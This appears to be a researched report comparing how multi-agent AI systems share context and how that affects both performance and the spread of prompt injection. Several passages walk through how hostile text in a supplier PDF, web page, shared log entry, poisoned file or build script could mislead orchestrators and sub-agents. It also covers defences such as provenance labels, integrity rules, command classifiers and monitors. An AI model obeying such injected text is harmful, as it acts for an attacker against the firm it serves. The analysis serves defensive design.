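These results are a weak guide to current systems. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, the attacks were simple, and the experiment covered only one laboratory and one type of harm. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is an imperfect measure of cooperation, because an agent could refuse them and still do its normal work well. They suggest measuring the whole system's results instead, as Kim and colleagues and Peters-Gill and colleagues later did.

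More recent work also suggests that a firm may be able to make its agents safer without making them less useful. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, found that attack success rates varied by up to 3.8 times between designs, with comparable or higher accuracy on ordinary tasks. But no design was safest in every case, and most of the multi-agent systems were more vulnerable than a single agent, so a firm would have to test each design on its own tasks, with and without attacks.

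## Designs that share some or all context

Designs between strict isolation and full sharing differ mainly in who decides what an agent sees. An orchestrator can share what it judges each sub-agent needs, or the agents can publish their findings for all to read. Wider sharing makes attacks easier and doesn't always improve the agents' work.

### One continuous history

In June 2025, Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued for sharing all context between agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025). The article describes a hypothetical orchestrator that has to build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. It asks one sub-agent for the background and another for the bird. The first misunderstands and produces something like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

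Sending both sub-agents the user's original request would not solve this, because earlier conversation and tool results can also affect what the request means. Yan therefore wanted agents to receive the full record of what earlier agents had done. Even then, two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices and may draw in different styles. Yan's default was a single agent that works step by step in one continuous history. If the history becomes too long for the context window, another model compresses it into the main events and decisions, though Yan admitted that this compression is hard to get right.

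The next day, Anthropic published a case for separate contexts, *How we built our multi-agent research system*. It describes a lead agent that plans how to answer a research question and saves the plan to memory. The lead agent then starts three to five sub-agents, which search in parallel, each with its own context, and return only their findings. It can start more sub-agents before it writes the answer. On an internal test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies and found the answer, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

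The 90.2% does not isolate the benefit of separate contexts, because the team also processed much more text. By Anthropic's figures, a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. On a different benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also agreed with Yan that teams were a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. Its early sub-agents often misread short instructions. When asked about a semiconductor shortage, one investigated the 2021 crisis in the car industry while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains.

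With a continuous history, text that an attacker inserts once stays in the model's context at every later step. In the purchasing office, the supplier's hidden line would still be there when the agent wrote the email, and the agent would have all its tools. Sub-agents that inherit the history would receive the line too, as in Cai and colleagues' demonstration with OpenClaw. Summarizing the history might remove the line, but most of the malicious rules in Xu and colleagues' tests survived summarization. A summary can also obscure that the words came from a supplier.

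### One writer and several advisers

Cognition now uses several agents, though it still advises against letting many write at once. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports success with designs in which one agent writes the code and others advise it. In one such design, a second agent reviews Devin's changes and finds an average of two bugs per submission, about 58% of them severe.

The review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand, which is surprising given the 2025 argument. Yan gives two main reasons. A reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions can question something the writer took for granted, such as an insecure method the user asked for. Models also make worse decisions as their context grows, a problem known as context rot, and the writer's context may hold hours of work. After the review, the writer uses what it knows about the user's wishes to decide which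 reported bugs to fix.

In another of Cognition's designs, a cheaper model that gets stuck sends its full context to a stronger one for advice, because it is bad at judging which parts the stronger model needs. Yan says this works well between two strong models but not yet when the first is much weaker. It also means that a hostile web page in the first model's context would reach the stronger model directly, whereas in the review design it could reach the reviewer only through the code.

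Cognition also lets one Devin coordinate several others. Each sub-agent runs on its own virtual machine and starts with a fresh context, but the coordinator can read the full record of its work and send it new instructions (Cognition, *Devin can now Manage Devins*, 2026). Text from a hostile page that one sub-agent reads could therefore reach the coordinator through that record, and the other sub-agents through the coordinator's instructions.

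Anthropic's position has changed less. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, and do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Both companies thus favour a hierarchy in which most agents have their own context, although Cognition's coordinator can see much more than the agents below it.

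### Context chosen by the orchestrator

An orchestrator can also decide how much context to pass to each sub-agent. AOrchestra, a system from February 2026, requires this decision for every delegation. Its orchestrator cannot search the web or run commands itself. At each step, it either ends the task or creates a sub-agent by filling in four fields: an instruction, a context, a set of tools and a model. The sub-agent works with only what those fields contain and returns a short summary, any useful files and any error messages. The orchestrator adds these to its history before deciding the next step.

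Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, tested how much context a sub-agent should get, using 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require searching the web and working with files. They changed only the context field and kept the model, tools and standing instructions the same. The table converts their percentages for each difficulty level into numbers of tasks.

| Context passed on | Easiest | Medium | Hardest | Total | Average in the paper |
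|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 19 | 22 of 27 | 3 of 4 | 42 of 50 (84%) | 86% |
| Everything | 18 of 19 | 21 of 27 | 3 of 4 | 42 of 50 (84%) | 84% |
| Selected by the orchestrator | 19 of 19 | 24 of 27 | 3 of 4 | 46 of 50 (92%) | 96% |

Two of the three averages in the paper do not match its scores by level. The order is nearly the same either way, but selected context leads by only four tasks in the converted figures, and a lead that small could easily be due to chance in a sample of 50.

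According to Ruan and colleagues, sub-agents without context lacked important details from earlier steps, while those with the full history used their context less well because it also included irrelevant material. This fits Yan's explanation of why a reviewer benefits from a clean start. The most useful result for security is that full context did no better than none, so a firm that restricts what sub-agents inherit may lose no performance on tasks like these.

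An attacker who gets text into one AOrchestra sub-agent at first reaches only that agent. To spread further, the text must remain in the sub-agent's summary, and the orchestrator must choose to pass it on. The orchestrator chooses by relevance, so a false delivery address in a quote might get through more easily than an obvious command. The worst case is a malicious summary that misleads the orchestrator itself, because the orchestrator also writes the next sub-agent's instruction and picks its tools. In the purchasing office, a misled orchestrator could create a mail agent and instruct it to send out the quotes. Multi-CaMeL blocks this route by keeping tool results out of instructions. AOrchestra has a separate field for context, but that field doesn't stop the orchestrator from copying tool results into the instruction.

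### Separate conversations in one set of files

Coding products often give each sub-agent its own context but let all of them edit the same files. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) tested this arrangement in OpenAI's Codex. The agents had to build whole programs, and hidden tests measured how much of each program worked. On the NL2Repo benchmark, the agents had only a written specification. On ProgramBench, they could also run the original program but couldn't read its code. The table gives average results for 30 randomly chosen tasks from each benchmark.

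| Benchmark and model | Tests passed, one agent | Tests passed, with sub-agents | Cost, one agent | Cost, with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Sub-agents added 1 to 5 percentage points at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost, and a single agent did as well or better for the same money. Even these gains are uncertain, because repeating a run with GPT-5.6 Sol changed a task's score by about 7 points on average, and a single task accounts for more than half of the gain with GPT-6.1 Sol.

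Sub-agents brought a larger gain on 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, but raised the cost by 275%. To find the causes of the gain, Lyu and colleagues gave a single agent some of the advantages of a team. Adding one sentence that told the agent to try out the original program thoroughly before writing any code raised its score by 6.7 points and its cost by 50%. Much of the benefit of sub-agents with this model therefore seems to have come from extra checking, which doesn't require a team. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent worked longer before stopping, and the gain from sub-agents fell to 2.8 points.

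Sub-agents also have the advantage of starting with an empty context. To test this, the researchers took three programs that a single agent had been writing for 8 to 12 hours. They let one copy of the agent continue its conversation, with the product's automatic compression, and cleared the other copy's context every three hours. The agents with cleared contexts made faster progress in the first hour in all six comparisons (three programs with two models), but the final scores were close in five of them.

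The exception was GPT-6.1 Sol's work on delta, a program that displays the differences between files. The agent that continued its conversation spent an hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes. Six hours later it still passed the same tests. Agents with a cleared context read the notes and the manual, checked many features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. Clearing the context closed most of the gap between one agent and a team on this task. It did not do so with GPT-5.6 Sol, perhaps because the single agent had put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file, while the team had split its code across 22 files.

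Clearing an agent's context would remove any hostile text from the conversation, apparently without harming the agent's work. But the new session reads the notes and code that the old one left behind, so one malicious change to those files can affect every later session and sub-agent that opens them. An attacker who changed the program's build script would not even need to manipulate another model, because the attacker's code would run the next time any agent built the program.

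### A common log

In DELM, a system introduced in June 2026, agents share a log and have no orchestrator. The first agent to start takes one part of the task and adds other parts to a queue, from which the others claim work. Each agent has its own context and working files. When it finds something useful, it adds a short entry to the log. An entry can record a fact with the evidence for it, an approach that failed, or the result of a finished subtask. Agents can also attach files for others to inspect or copy. An agent checking the log sees only what is new each time. Nobody can edit an entry, so an agent that finds a mistake adds a correction.

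In one run, two agents separately started adjusting the same five measurements of an optical device. One saw the other's claim in the log, stopped its search and went back to a different part of the design. In AOrchestra, neither would have known about the other unless the orchestrator noticed the overlap.

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context*, compared DELM with a single agent and with orchestrated teams, but not with a team of isolated agents. The table gives their results on ten long tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which agents work through a command line. The single agent was Codex when the model was GPT-6 Astra and Claude Code when it was Claude Opus 5.5. The costs cover all the agents working on a task.

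| Arrangement | GPT-6 Astra: success | Time | Cost | Opus 5.5: success | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.7% | 27 min | $9.01 | 81.7% | 131 min | $20.31 |
| The product's own sub-agents | 71.7% | 20 min | $25.80 | 80.0% | 139 min | $30.88 |
| AOrchestra | 70.0% | 26 min | $11.94 | 76.7% | 157 min | $24.22 |
| DELM, two agents | 85.0% | 17 min | $13.65 | 93.3% | 65 min | $17.91 |
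| DELM, four agents | 81.7% | 13 min | $23.90 | 89.2% | 53 min | $29.98 |

DELM's gain in speed is more certain than its gain in success rate. With GPT-6 Astra, the success rates of both DELM and the single agent had a standard deviation of about 12 to 13 points across three runs, as large as DELM's lead. Still, DELM with two agents also had the best or second-best success rate on ten long software tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE. It reached 98.3% with GPT-6 Astra and 88.3% with Opus 5.5, compared with 88.3% and 71.7% for a single agent. The researchers chose tasks on which a single agent took a long time, and they expect less benefit on short ones.

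When Mao and colleagues replaced DELM's shared log with direct messages, two agents were hardly faster than one, but their success rate fell by no more than about 3 points, which preserved most of their lead over a single agent. A firm that considers a shared log too dangerous might accept slower work so that each message reaches only the agents that need it.

Anthropic tried a similar design with many more agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One lead agent assigned work to the other 999. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no internet access, but all could read and write to a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. They also submitted proofs to a shared collection of files.

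An earlier team of dozens of agents had taken 11 days, using a platform built for formal mathematics and directed by a researcher. Before the company adopted that platform, its agents had lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The new run suggests that a general-purpose database can be enough to keep a very large team coordinated. However, the new run also used a newer model and started with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier project, so the database does not explain all the improvement.

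A shared log gives a single malicious entry the widest reach. Every DELM agent reads new entries when it starts a subproblem and again before it submits its work, so no agent has to forward the malicious text for it to spread. Before submitting, an agent must also address every reported failure that affects its solution, so one false report that a safe method doesn't work could influence the whole team. The false report would stay in the log even after a correction was added below it.

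An attacker could also poison an attached file and present it as an update. Across 720 agent runs, DELM agents copied shared files 5,237 times, and in about 80% of the runs they later copied a revised version of a file they already had. Ordinary mistakes already seem to spread through shared work. Mao and colleagues suggest that four agents succeeded less often than two partly because one faulty shared result can end up in several solutions.

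Anthropic's agents had more protection. They had no internet access, so they could not pick up a hostile web page during the run, and the proof checker would reject an invalid proof no matter who wrote it or why. The notes in the database had no such check, so a false claim that another agent had already proved a statement could still waste many agents' time.

### Protections for shared memory

Agents can share a store of information that is divided by sensitivity to limit access. AgentSafe, a 2025 design, sorts information into security levels and lets each agent read only the levels it has permission to read. It also checks who sent a message and screens what enters memory. The AgentSafe paper reports that the design stopped more than 80% of attacks. In the purchasing office, dividing the store this way could prevent the document agent from reading salaries while it has a supplier's PDF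 in its context.

Levels of secrecy don't determine which information agents should trust, though. A supplier's price list might not be secret, so every agent, including the mail agent, would have permission to read it. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba proposed the opposite rule, under which a trusted program may not read less trusted data. A firm that wants to protect both its secrets and its actions needs both rules. Under Biba's rule, the mail agent could not read notes that the document agent wrote after opening a PDF.

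Restricting write access limits attacks at an earlier stage. Cognition allows only one writer, though it adopted this rule to keep code consistent. In Anthropic's experiment, each agent worked on its own copy of the files and had to submit its changes to the common version, where software checked the proofs. The sandbox that stopped AgentWorm went further and discarded every change to an agent's instruction file. DELM could not work under such a strict rule because its agents have to write to the log, but it could limit agents that read outside content to adding facts in a fixed form, such as a supplier's name and a price.

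Provenance labels let agents keep sharing context but show where each entry came from. Signed messages, one form of provenance label, stopped most attacks between agents in the six-agent financial system. DELM already shows which agent wrote an entry and has fields for evidence, but these would not expose a supplier's instruction that an honest agent had copied from a PDF, because the entry would carry the honest agent's name. A more useful label would list everything the agent had read before writing the entry.

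Such labels work better when agents have small contexts. An agent with one long history soon reads something untrusted, and everything it writes after that needs a warning. Separate contexts therefore help even in a system with a common log, because some entries can still be labeled as trusted.

Screening entries before they are stored does not depend on agents respecting labels. Torres and colleagues' checks on notes worked well, but only against attackers who did not know about them. Anthropic's team used a classifier to check every shell command and file edit before it ran. Because the agents reached the database through the shell, these checks also covered what they wrote to it. A separate monitor reviewed all the agents' actions. Martin describes these as layers, arguing that no single defence is enough to contain a team of agents.

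These results come from different systems, so they can't show which degree of sharing gives the best balance. AOrchestra's context test and DELM's test without the log both changed what agents share while keeping almost everything else the same, but neither included an attacker. Researchers could easily extend AOrchestra's test by putting a hostile instruction into the orchestrator's history, running the same 50 tasks with no context, full context and selected context, and recording how many tasks the system completes and how often the attack succeeds.
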